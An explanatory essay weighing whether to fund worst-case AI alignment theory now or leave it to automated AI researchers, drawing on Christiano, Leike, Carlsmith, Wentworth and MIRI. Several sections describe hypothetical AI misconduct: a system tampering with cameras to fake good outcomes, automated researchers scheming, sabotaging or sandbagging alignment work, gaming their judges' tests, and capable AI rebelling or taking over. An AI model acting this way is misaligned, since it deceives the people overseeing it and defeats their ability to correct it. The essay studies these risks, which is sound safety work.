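# Should worst-case alignment theory be funded now if AI may later do alignment research?

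## What worst-case alignment theory is, and the choice a funder faces

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when nobody can check what the systems do. Most of their work is experimental. They train a model, look for bad behaviour and try to correct it. A smaller part of the work is theoretical, and some of that is worst-case alignment theory, the search for methods or guarantees that would hold even if training produced the worst system it plausibly could.

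Several AI developers plan to have AI systems do much of the research needed to align later systems. If that plan works, AI systems could also produce worst-case alignment theory, perhaps sooner and more cheaply than people can. Foundations, governments and companies that fund alignment research therefore have to decide whether to pay people to develop this theory now or wait.

### Why nobody knows how hard alignment is

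Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) introduces the alignment problem by noting that a chess novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. Developers today correct a language model largely by having people or other models judge its answers, then training it towards the answers that score well. This works as long as the judges can tell good work from bad. When a system is far more competent than its judges, a high score shows only that the work looked good to them, and a system with the wrong goal could earn the same score as one with the right goal. Developers also need the system to behave well for the right reasons, or its good behaviour may stop in situations nobody checks.

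How hard alignment will be is an open question. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, the techniques of that time, such as training on human ratings, are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic split this scenario into "medium-easy" cases, where developers get far by improving existing techniques, and "medium-hard" cases, where the best bet is to work out what a neural network computes internally. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI.

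For the funding question, it is more useful to divide this range into easy and hard worlds. In an easy world, present methods, improved by ordinary trial and error, are enough. In a hard world, methods that work on present models fail on far more capable ones, so safety needs new theory. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario is not a hard world, because no theory could deliver an aligned system there. Theory could at most help show that the problem has no solution, which would still be worth knowing for anyone with the power to stop development.

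Tests of present models do not settle which world we are in. Anthropic noted in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the company, gives the best case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His team measures alignment by automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and simple changes to the training data removed some kinds of bad behaviour almost entirely. Leike adds that researchers have so far worked "on easy mode", because they can still read and understand what the models produce.

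Researchers disagree even about how aligned current models are. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, downplay problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Opinions differ even more about future models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In the same article, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, expects much to break down once models are qualitatively far beyond human ability.

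Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) why the good news so far tells him little about the hard cases. He borrows a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah that runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. Removing misbehaviour that developers can easily detect is steam-engine work. Hubinger thinks it very possible that alignment as a whole is as hard as Apollo. His main worry is training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, and it goes in steps:

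- Success at such tasks rewards gathering resources and influence.
- Enough training of this kind is likely to produce a system that pursues goals of its own over long periods.
- Such a system has a reason to behave well during training, since that protects its goals from being changed.
- From then on, training that rewards results puts no pressure on the goals, which can be anything.

Early in 2024 he put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 per cent. Nearly two years later he still thought it was the most serious threat, and one that researchers had rarely encountered because developers had done so little training of this kind. His argument is a forecast and the figure is a personal estimate, but audits of 2025 models could not have ruled out the mechanism he describes.

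Anthropic's more recent statements do not narrow the range much. Hubinger said in September 2026 that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* retired the company's alignment goal in its current form while the company reconsiders which goals work best. This suggests that Anthropic is still working out what to aim at, but it is hardly an admission of failure, because the company reported that it had done much of what the goal required.

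### The worst-case method

Paul Christiano, the theorist who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the worst-case approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He wanted to prevent egregious misalignment, his term for an AI system strategically deceiving its developers and resisting correction. Most techniques against it depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how their behaviour changes with size. Without knowing those facts, a researcher can still look for a training method that would work whatever they turn out to be. Christiano also wanted the method to remain competitive, since developers will not use a safe method that yields much weaker systems.

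In worst-case alignment theory, a researcher proposes a training method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a misaligned system. One such story is enough to reject the proposal, even if the story is unlikely, as long as it contradicts nothing known about the world. The researcher then repairs or replaces the method and starts again.

Christiano's first example is a system that predicts what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video it expects them to like best. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than its raters do. Some of the possible plans involve gaining influence in ways that no rater can see and using it to tamper with the cameras. A faked video can look better than any real outcome, so the system chooses a plan that produces one. Christiano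 did not know whether this would ever happen, but the possibility was enough reason for him to look for something better.

The natural repair is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they have missed. He found a counterexample to this too. The system may use a model of the world that took an enormous search to find, and that nobody can break into pieces small enough for an assistant to explain. Another repair is to search only for models of the world that people can understand. The loop tests objections as well as proposals, and his original objection to this repair failed. He had imagined a system that simulates physics atom by atom, but a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the same computer. A less extreme version of the objection survived.

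Christiano saw two ways for the work to succeed. Researchers might find a precise method for which nobody can find a failure story, which he gave a 25 to 50 per cent chance. Or they might learn why every method fails in some simple case, which would show what makes alignment hard. He expected the case for safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break them, rather than on a strict proof. He also expected the practical work that follows to cost orders of magnitude more than the theory.

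The standard has practical advantages, even though it looks impossibly strict. Finding one way for a method to fail is often easier than working out how it will usually behave. Simple invented cases are fair tests, because the method should work in those too. Researchers also don't have to forecast what AI will look like in ten years.

The worst-case approach also has drawbacks. A strict worst-case researcher will discard a technique that fails only in a far-fetched case, even though it might work well in the real one. The approach depends heavily on what counts as "plausible", and Christiano had no exact definition of the word. He conceded that the problem, as he stated it, was "incredibly imprecise".

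### Kinds of theory, and how they differ from experiments

Discussions of alignment theory often cover three lines of work. Research on eliciting latent knowledge aims to get a trained model to report the information it has, including facts its supervisors cannot observe. The theory of debate studies which rules make honesty the best strategy for AI systems arguing against each other before a less capable judge. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for an idealised agent to have goals, hold beliefs and make decisions, in particular about itself. It fits the worst-case label least well, since much of it aims to clarify concepts and does not propose a training method.

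Debate is the best example of what a guarantee might look like. It is a form of scalable oversight, which means methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made debate the first focus of its 2025 research agenda. The team wants asymptotic guarantees, proofs that a training process with enough resources (good human data, training time, a large enough network) yields a system that meets a given specification. Such a proof will usually establish a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate.

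Standard learning theory treats errors as randomly scattered. If, for example, the error rate ε is 0.001 and a system makes a million decisions, about a thousand will be wrong, and most of those will probably not matter. The team points out that, in the worst case, an advanced system chooses where its errors fall. It could then make all thousand errors on the decisions that matter most. Only the first system is safe to use, even though both have the same error rate.

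The institute admits it is far from having such guarantees. One known obstacle is that a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument so complex that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute it.

Experimental work starts from existing models. Anthropic argued in 2023 that science advances fastest when researchers can keep checking their ideas against reality, and that people who reason "from the armchair alone" may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Experiments also give quick, measurable results, while a new idea in worst-case theory has no comparable measure of success. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), for example, a Claude model tried over 50 remedies for another model's alignment failures in 60 hours.

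Experiments are limited because the models researchers can test differ from the ones they worry about. UK AISI suspects that evidence from current models alone may be too weak, and that full formal verification of an AI system may be infeasible, so it wants theory and experiment to support each other. Christiano also favoured doing both at once. He gave about a 50% chance that no great theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter.

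### The decision and the three positions

A funder can spend the next unit of money or researcher time on people who do worst-case theory now, or spend it on something else and leave theory until AI systems can do it. This choice is separate from whether theory matters at all. A funder may think theory indispensable and still prefer to wait, or doubt its value and still fund a little as insurance. The choice should depend on what difference the unit makes. If AI systems would have proved the same theorem early enough to be useful anyway, a grant that produces it two years earlier adds little beyond having it sooner.

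Funders would have work to pay for now. UK AISI judged in 2025 that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists, although it funds such research itself and gave no count. But a funder who waits for AI to do this research might not have to wait long. Anthropic now considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include AI. A two-year grant made today would still be running then. However, Anthropic says only that this is plausible, and a system that can do the work of an AI laboratory is not necessarily good at alignment theory.

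Whether AI would be good at alignment research depends partly on the kind of task. A crisp task has clear success criteria that experts agree on, and the standard example is proving a stated theorem. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and it is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is also systematically flawed. Worst-case theory involves both. Checking a proof is crisp, but deciding whether the theorem's assumptions fit a real training run is fuzzy, and a mistake there can make a correct proof useless.

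The other difficulty is trust. An AI system is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and such a system could deliver theory with a flaw placed where people are unlikely to look. People who examine the work have some chance of catching such a flaw, or an honest mistake, but only until the hand-off, the point after which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that AI-done alignment research is safe and sound. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith regards automating alignment research as especially important, and so tries to distinguish the ways it can fail.

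Funders and researchers who accept all of this can still take three positions:

- Leave theory to AI. People should concentrate on building an AI system that does alignment research as well as they do and that they can trust (an alignment MVP, for minimum viable product), and let it work on the hard problems. Leike argues for this.
- Fund theory as a hedge. People should develop it now because it pays off in the worlds where AI research fails or cannot be trusted.
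- Fund theory as preparation. People should work out the problems now so that AI researchers later have well-posed questions to answer, and people have tests by which to judge the answers.

A funder can support worst-case theory both as a hedge and as preparation. Hubinger calls automated alignment research a very good plan and still wants people to work on the hard parts themselves, for reasons that draw on both. The two aims can require funding different work, though. A hedge has to work without AI doing alignment research, so a funder who wants one should look for theory that people could develop into a usable method. Preparation can stop much earlier, at a precise question and a way to recognise a correct answer.

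## The case for leaving theory to AI researchers

The plan behind the first position dates from March 2022, when Leike proposed on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that researchers stop looking for a once-and-for-all solution to alignment. He argued that people can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and that aligning superintelligence may not be one of them. He suggested aiming instead for an alignment MVP, a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its successors.

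Leike, then at OpenAI, thought this goal was easier for several reasons. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It would not need access to the real world, and it would not have to reveal everything it knew as long as it was sometimes helpful. Alignment research also had more good ideas than people to pursue them, so automation would let organisations turn computing power, and therefore money, into progress. People would mainly have to judge ideas, which Leike thought was easier than coming up with them. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said this was true of "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research.

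His proposal also included a reply to sceptics. He argued that if people can't judge alignment proposals even with AI help, then proposals from human theorists face the same problem, because nobody could tell which to adopt.

### From Superalignment to the 2028 target

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

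To align this first researcher, the team wanted to use AI systems to help people evaluate difficult work, to automate the search for bad behaviour and its causes inside the network, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them. All of this work is experimental. The announcement described superintelligence alignment as "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited applications from machine learning experts, including those who had never worked on alignment.

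The team lasted less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI moved the team's work into other research teams in May 2024. Sutskever left the company that month, and Leike now works at Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never provided the computing power it had promised the team.

OpenAI kept the aim. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the first. Its "intern" carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system is meant to advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision,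 and Fortune (2026) adds that it could set its own research questions. That would be a big step up for worst-case theory, because much of a theorist's work is finding the right question, and an intern needs someone else to do that first.

The target also shows a drawback that Leike pointed out in 2022. A system that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, so it may speed up the development of dangerous systems more than the work to make them safe. He expected AI research to become automated anyway, in which case working on an alignment MVP would hardly change the overall pace. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) makes a similar point in favour of the plan, that safety research has to be automated to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

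Leike's latest and boldest version of this argument is in *Alignment is not solved*. He writes that "our job is not to align superintelligence directly", and that people only need to build a minimum viable product (MVP) that they trust more than themselves to do alignment research well. He argues that they should be able to follow its work because alignment research is their own field, and that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, the MVP could too. Leike considers such a system "in sight" and expects it to emerge from many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers improve their safeguards along the way.

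### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most careful argument for this plan. He compares two paths to an aligned superintelligence. On the humans-only path, people do all the research. On the other path, people first build an alignment MVP and then use its help. The argument has four steps:

1. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, since it could safely do alignment research at least as well as the best people. Weaker systems would probably count too, and they should be no harder to align. Building an MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
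2. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build an MVP.
3. With an MVP they could then build the superintelligence too, because it would do the research they would have done themselves, at least as well and much faster.
4. The reverse may not hold. People might be able to build an MVP and still be unable to align a superintelligence without its help.

The MVP path is therefore available whenever the humans-only path is, and perhaps in other cases too. Carlsmith also thinks it is probably quicker. He admits that building a helper can take longer than doing the task yourself, as with designing a robot to fold one load of laundry. A helper saves time when the task is hard, the helper would be very useful, and building it is much easier than doing the task. He thinks alignment plausibly meets all three conditions. Someone could dispute the last by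 arguing that nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence already arises in safely automating expert research. Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring new problems.

Speed matters because AI systems may soon do most of the work of making AI more capable. If safety research still depended on "slow, scarce humans", it would probably run out of time unless the problem turned out to be small or developers slowed down a great deal. This is a serious objection to paying theorists now, because even a brilliant research programme that needs twenty years would be of little use if only three were available.

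But the argument compares whole paths, while a funder decides on the next grant. Carlsmith himself is unsure whether anyone ever expected to follow the humans-only path. The MVP path also requires people to do work before the MVP exists, and the four steps don't specify what that work should be. For a funder, the main question is whether people need new theory to build the MVP.

Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that building an MVP won't require major conceptual advances that experiments cannot test. He points out that a developer can build an AI system that does physics without making progress in physics, and the same may be true of alignment. But the comparison is more reassuring about the system's ability than about its trustworthiness, because experiments can expose a bad automated physicist and nobody has an equivalent test for much of alignment theory. Carlsmith accepts that an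 MVP may still require serious conceptual advances.

### Using experiments to automate theory

Carlsmith also contrasts conceptual research with fields where people can check claims by experiment, such as biology and physics, or by proof, as in mathematics. Neither method can settle conceptual research, he argues, so people judge it mainly by thinking about it. Philosophy is an example, and philosophers have disagreed about the same questions for centuries. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside this category because physicists could test its predictions.

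Much of worst-case theory belongs there as well. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include the original work on eliciting latent knowledge, the first proposal for debate and attempts to formalise agency. This is the research he is most worried about automating. He proposes to automate experimental research first, then use huge amounts of it to develop better ways of judging conceptual work. Automated researchers could, for example:

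- keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help;
- plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people notice;
- ask a model that has seen no recent data to forecast events that have already happened;
- train a model on easy problems and check its work on harder ones, as evidence of how it would behave on problems too hard for anyone to check.

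They could also study what goes on inside AI systems and look for signs of scheming, to give people reasons to trust the AI researcher as well as its output.

This avoids the circularity of having to do a lot of conceptual research in order to automate it. But each test uses a question whose answer somebody already has or can find out. Whether the results carry over to new theory, for which nobody has an answer, is itself a matter of judgement. Carlsmith concedes that such tests are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research.

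Leike's team focused its scalable oversight work on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025, but it made little progress and does not really know why. Leike's best guess is that reasoning does not help with the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable answers. Automated researchers could run far more experiments and might succeed where the team failed, but this step of the plan is still unproven.

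Leike thinks developers can make a lot of progress without solving this problem. In several areas of alignment research they can already measure success, such as by how often an automated audit finds misbehaviour. In other areas, they could write down criteria for good research and refine those criteria as models learn to exploit them. Models with poor research taste could try many things, and people could pick the most interesting results for the models to replicate. This plan seems reasonable for experiments, but worst-case theory is not among Leike's measurable areas, and repeating an argument does not show that its assumptions are right.

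Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI researchers work on failures that benchmarks can measure, and they class eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, wants people to separately track the automation of experiments, conceptual research and direct work on particular models. The three differ in what it takes to automate them and in how much harm a subtly misaligned AI researcher could do. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for present AI systems. A funder should therefore not expect theory to become cheap soon just because an automated intern succeeds at well-defined tasks.

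### Theory at its dearest

The economic argument for waiting would apply even if theory were indispensable. Suppose that in two years AI researchers can do a theorist's work for a hundredth of the cost. A funder who waits until then could buy a hundred times as much theory as one who spends the same money now.

In episode 24 of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP, 2023), Leike estimated that if AI systems did 99 to 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, output would rise between ten and a thousand times. If AI systems take over a share *a* of the working time and do their part almost instantly, the same people can produce at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as much. That limit is a hundredfold increase at 99% and a thousandfold increase, the top of Leike's range, at 99.9%.

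By the same formula, theory may not become so cheap, because people would still have to decide which theorem is worth proving and whether its assumptions fit a real training run. If those decisions took a fifth of their time, output could rise at most fivefold, however little the AI systems cost.

A rough rule for the funder is to wait if *p* × *k* × *d* is greater than 1. Here *p* is the chance that AI researchers arrive in time and do work people can rely on, *k* is how many times more theory the same money will buy then, and *d* is the value of a result then relative to the same result today. Suppose a later result is worth half as much. Waiting is then better if *p* is above 2% when theory becomes a hundred times cheaper, or above 40% when it becomes only five times cheaper.

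This rule is biased toward waiting. It assumes that a hundred times as much theory is worth a hundred times as much, which is false if a few good results would be enough. It also averages over all possible outcomes, whereas a funder may care most about having some results if research by AI fails.

So far, the measured savings are far below a hundredfold. In an informal poll from around November 2025 that Leike mentions, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output is proportional to staff numbers, that makes each remaining person about 11 to 33% more productive. Use has grown quickly since. Fortune reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every human workday. But as eWeek points out, that figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to AI agents, not how many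 researchers they could replace.

Low prices also help only if someone spends money on the research. The developers own the most capable models and most of the computing power needed to run them, and they will have other uses for both. OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team is only one case, but it concerned this kind of research. A foundation that saves its theory budget for later is relying on developers to let it buy the access it needs.

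### How the plan could fail

Carlsmith's comparison of paths holds only if people can obtain an MVP safely, recognise it as one and give it enough time. He lists many ways for this to go wrong:

- Research at the level of the best experts may not be enough to solve alignment, however much of it AI systems do.
- People may be unable to evaluate the research. A model could tell its judges what they like to hear, cheat on their tests or produce work that leaves them with no idea what to think.
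- The system may be scheming. It could sabotage its research or deliberately hold back good work, which researchers call sandbagging.
- Developers may lack data, because alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work. They may also fail to put in the tedious effort of adapting a model to the task.
- The MVP may arrive too late, or its owners may give it too little computing power, staff, money or attention.

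He is fairly hopeful about the problem of scheming. In 2025 he thought current models were quite unlikely to be scheming, and if AI advances quickly, the first automated researchers may be built in much the same way. If they do scheme, developers might detect and prevent it. As a last resort, which he finds frightening, developers could use research from scheming systems where they can check it very thoroughly. That would be more promising for experiments and proofs than for conceptual work. Anthropic wants to address sabotage and sandbagging soon, because the first models that can automate much of AI research would also take on the first important autonomous alignment projects.

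Recognising an MVP could be as hard as building one. Anyone who believes that people could solve alignment by themselves seems committed to believing that people would recognise a solution. Carlsmith replies that people would then be judging the work of colleagues, and they usually have good evidence that their colleagues are honestly trying. They may have no such evidence about an AI system. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so they may not agree on whether a system has reached the level of the best experts.

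Carlsmith has no clever solution to a lack of time and investment. He expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do expert alignment research, so somebody will probably have a capable enough system for at least a short period before an escape. Its usefulness would depend on how long that period lasts. In *AI #193*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's S-1, a document that companies file before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration in AI progress caused by AI. A week later, in *AI #194*, thezvi reported that many people had sharply shortened their forecasts after a study by METR, which measures AI capabilities, but thought they had overreacted.

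Faster AI progress does not clearly favour either side. It shortens the wait for cheap theory and gives today's grants less time to produce results. But it also gives an MVP less time to develop new theory, test it and get developers to use it before much more powerful systems arrive. This is why Carlsmith wants developers to be able to slow down even if the plan succeeds.

### Who holds this position

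The strong version of this position is that funders should spend little on theory now. The weak version is that automating alignment research is the priority, which leaves open how much to spend on theory. Leike and Carlsmith both argue only for the weak version.

Leike comes closer to making this case. He says that people do not have to align superintelligence themselves, and his 2022 proposal did not rely on people having fundamentally new ideas about alignment. But these claims are about what people need to achieve before AI systems can take over the research, not whether to stop paying theorists. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute.

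Carlsmith explicitly leaves open how people should divide their effort between automating safety work and doing it themselves. He worries that they may try to automate it too early, when a slightly better model would have done it far more efficiently. He doesn't recommend a balance between experimental and conceptual research either, but he thinks conceptual work can help people choose between experiments and argue that an MVP is safe. He also warns that talk of leaving the problem to AI may hide how much people still have to do.

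A funder could still reach the strong form from their arguments by adding two premises. The first is that people can build an MVP without new theory, and Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about this. The second is that the MVP will then have enough time and computing power to produce the theory, but he considers the risk that it won't "extremely serious".

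## The case for theory made by people, in case AI research fails

A funder who leaves theory to AI relies on developers to build a trustworthy AI researcher and to notice if they fail. Those who favor funding human theorists as a hedge doubt that developers can do either. They expect AI research on alignment to go wrong, perhaps unnoticed, so they want people to develop theory that will be available even if it does.

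In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the fullest argument for this doubt. He thinks the main obstacle is the ignorance of the people who instruct the AI. Most proposals for automating alignment research try to make the AI a better or more honest expert, which does not fix that ignorance.

### The ignorant client

Wentworth starts from a comedy sketch, *The Expert*, in which a client wants seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can draw them, and the client takes this to mean that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks this normally happens when people pay for intellectual work they could not do themselves. Anyone who asks an AI system to solve alignment would be such a client, and "probably a very ignorant one".

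The client doesn't know what she needs, which questions to ask or whether her request makes sense. A well-meaning expert has to guess what she wants and may guess wrong. They may also believe they understand each other when neither knows what the other means. A less scrupulous expert can sell her something that looks right and hide its faults.

She may not have hired an expert at all. People need some expertise to tell an expert from an impostor. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argues that people without taste can't recognise a good designer. With AI, training and prompting replace hiring. Judges who can't tell expert alignment research from confident nonsense will reward both, and the model will learn to produce whichever is easier. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, which replies to Wentworth and others, sums up the worry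 as "garbage-in, garbage-out".

In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a GPT model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action the model has just proposed. The model produces the sort of text that would follow such a question on the internet, without working out its best answer or trying to deceive anyone. A colleague with tools for inspecting the network correctly reports that the model is only predicting text. Their boss is relieved that it is not trying to deceive them and decides to trust the answer, and nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether people will be happy.

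This example is dated because it uses GPT-3, and developers now train models much more heavily to answer questions. Wentworth expected at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to spot the problem, and he expected real failures to be subtler. But the boss's mistake does not depend on the model. He tested for one kind of failure and took a good result as evidence that nothing else was wrong.

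The boss also doesn't know that he has failed, so he will carry on as before. Trial and error only works if people can see the error, which is why Wentworth thinks developers cannot simply try automated alignment research and fix whatever goes wrong.

He considers better interfaces as a partial remedy. He retells a story in which pilots of one aircraft kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever looked just like the flap lever beside it. Adding a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever solved the problem. An interface could likewise remind users that a model's words may not match reality. However, its designer would have to know which mistakes users were likely to make, which would require understanding alignment.

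### Checking is often easier than inventing

Jonathan Paulson objected in the comments on Wentworth's post that its argument "proves way too much". Most office work is done for people who could not do it alone. Tim Cook, then head of Apple, could not have designed an iPhone by himself, and no chief executive of Boeing could design a modern aircraft. They can still run their companies because they can often be confident that work is right without being able to do it. Paulson added that the people using an AI's ideas about alignment would be AI researchers and engineers, who already read papers from other labs and decide what to believe.

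Wentworth replied that when outsourcing succeeds, it is usually because the buyer could have done the work, wants a standard product, or only needs to keep up appearances. Medicine works even though placebos easily fool patients, because doctors can judge other doctors to some extent. He guessed that Steve Jobs could have done any single part of the iPhone's design, and that Boeing's aircraft are probably "wildly suboptimal" because the company lacks a leader like that. He offered no evidence for either guess, and a suboptimal aircraft can still fly. Paulson's argument is stronger here, but all of Paulson's examples are products whose failures customers would notice.

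Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, developed this point with the example of the Moon landing, which was hard to engineer, but anyone could see the astronauts land and come home. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for it without knowing any rocket science. Non-experts can buy difficult work this way if they can verify the result, experts believe they will be paid, and the task is possible. DirectedEvolution accepted that alignment fails the first condition for now, because bad solutions can be intuitively compelling.

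A buyer who notices a failure may still be unable to fix it. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic-tank business, paid for an app to keep track of his customers, and the result was a mess. Simon Fischer pointed out that people can see that software is slow without knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed, and said his uncle had seen it too but could not afford to keep hiring until he found a competent developer. Cheap AI labour would help here, because developers could discard bad work and try again many times, but it would not help with bad work that looks good.

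Fischer also joked that Wentworth's claim would settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. If outsourcing only worked for people who could have done the job themselves, checking would never be easier than solving. Wentworth answered that complexity theory, the field behind this question, starts with a formally specified problem. He said outsourcing usually fails in practice because the specification doesn't match what the client wants or the expert has misunderstood it. Fischer mostly agreed, but thought Wentworth should then describe the difficulty as one of specifying and verifying solutions.

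Someone who delegates worst-case theory can check a proof they couldn't have found, but they still have to know whether the theorem is the one they need.

In a later review of the post, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy said she thought Wentworth had been uncharitable, because he had not addressed his opponents' main source of hope, that validating an idea is easier than generating it. If this were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment could not convince people any better than someone who had not.

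But Kosoy also had doubts about outsourcing alignment research to AI. Developers could train an AI to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, but they could only test this on subjects they understand, so they would not know whether it still worked for alignment research. Reckless developers might also get a reckless plan from their AI. She thought outsourcing could be somewhat useful if developers took one step at a time, thought hard about each proposal and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. Another commenter, aysja, was more pessimistic, arguing that a theory of how to read a network's internals could leave out the one piece needed to detect deception, and its readers might have no way to tell.

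### If people cannot recognise a solution

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised the objection that matters most for a funder, which is that if people are too ignorant to recognise a good idea about alignment, their own research will fail too. Wentworth's argument would then be a reason for despair, not for preferring human theorists. Leike had made much the same reply to sceptics in 2022. Byrnes still preferred research by people, but for other reasons.

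One of Wentworth's two answers was that people who want to leave alignment to AI are usually trying to avoid its hard problems, so they have not thought deeply about what they are asking for. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, said this was not true of him. He wanted people to work directly on alignment now, partly or even mostly so that they could automate it better later. He also thought that if today's researchers could succeed with much more time, they would be reasonably likely to succeed with many AI systems of roughly human ability. Wentworth called him a good role model and hoped more people would follow his example.

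Wentworth's better answer is that people who cannot judge an AI's alignment research today may be able to judge more of it after several years of work on the problem. In his post, he had already made developing this expertise his main advice to anyone who hopes to outsource alignment. He meant expertise in aligning systems much smarter than people, rather than tricks that work on present models. He thought researchers should work on the hardest parts so that they know what to ask and which failures to look for. He expected their understanding to remain limited, since they have no systems that smart to test, but thought even a partial improvement would help.

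DirectedEvolution wondered whether people could avoid the problem by judging proposed methods of verification instead. Wentworth imagined the client from the sketch hiring someone to work out how to check the lines. She would still know no geometry when she checked their plan, so Wentworth thought she would do better to draw some lines herself.

This weakens Byrnes's objection but doesn't remove it. If people can become more expert, they won't necessarily choose badly, and paying them to study the problem is worthwhile. But greater expertise also makes delegation safer, because a client who knows why twenty approaches failed is in a good position to judge the next one, whether a person or a machine proposes it. Wentworth's argument therefore supports funding human theorists without showing that they must solve the problem themselves.

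### When a capable enough AI is already dangerous

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mainly on alignment for most of its more than twenty years, gives a different reason for not relying on AI. It worries less that people will know too little to judge an AI's work than that the AI itself will be dangerous. In May 2026 it repeated its view that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe (MIRI 2026). *IABIED Book Review* recounts that MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, take the same position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

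If that is right, developers have to get the theory from a system weak enough to be safe. *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, which would leave developers little time to do this. MIRI expects weaker systems to mix skills above and below the human level, and stronger ones to fall well outside the human range.

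Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, applies this reasoning directly to automated alignment research. He discusses a thought experiment by Greenblatt in which AI systems outperform the best human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy, and are almost perfectly aligned with what their developer wanted. Joe Rogero argues that such systems are already too dangerous to rely on:

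- With the speed of current models and many copies, this much ability might be enough to take over the world.
- All instructions contain conflicts and ambiguities. A system good enough at resolving them to do this work would also be good at examining its own goals.
- Alignment research would have it spend the equivalent of years thinking about what drives AI systems.
- If its goals differ from those of people, it will almost certainly find out, and it may then see no reason to help.

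He doesn't think weaker systems solve the problem. He doubts that an AI could be capable enough to solve alignment but not capable enough to rebel successfully or to design a successor that could. Even if such a level of ability exists, he expects developers racing to build more capable systems not to stop there.

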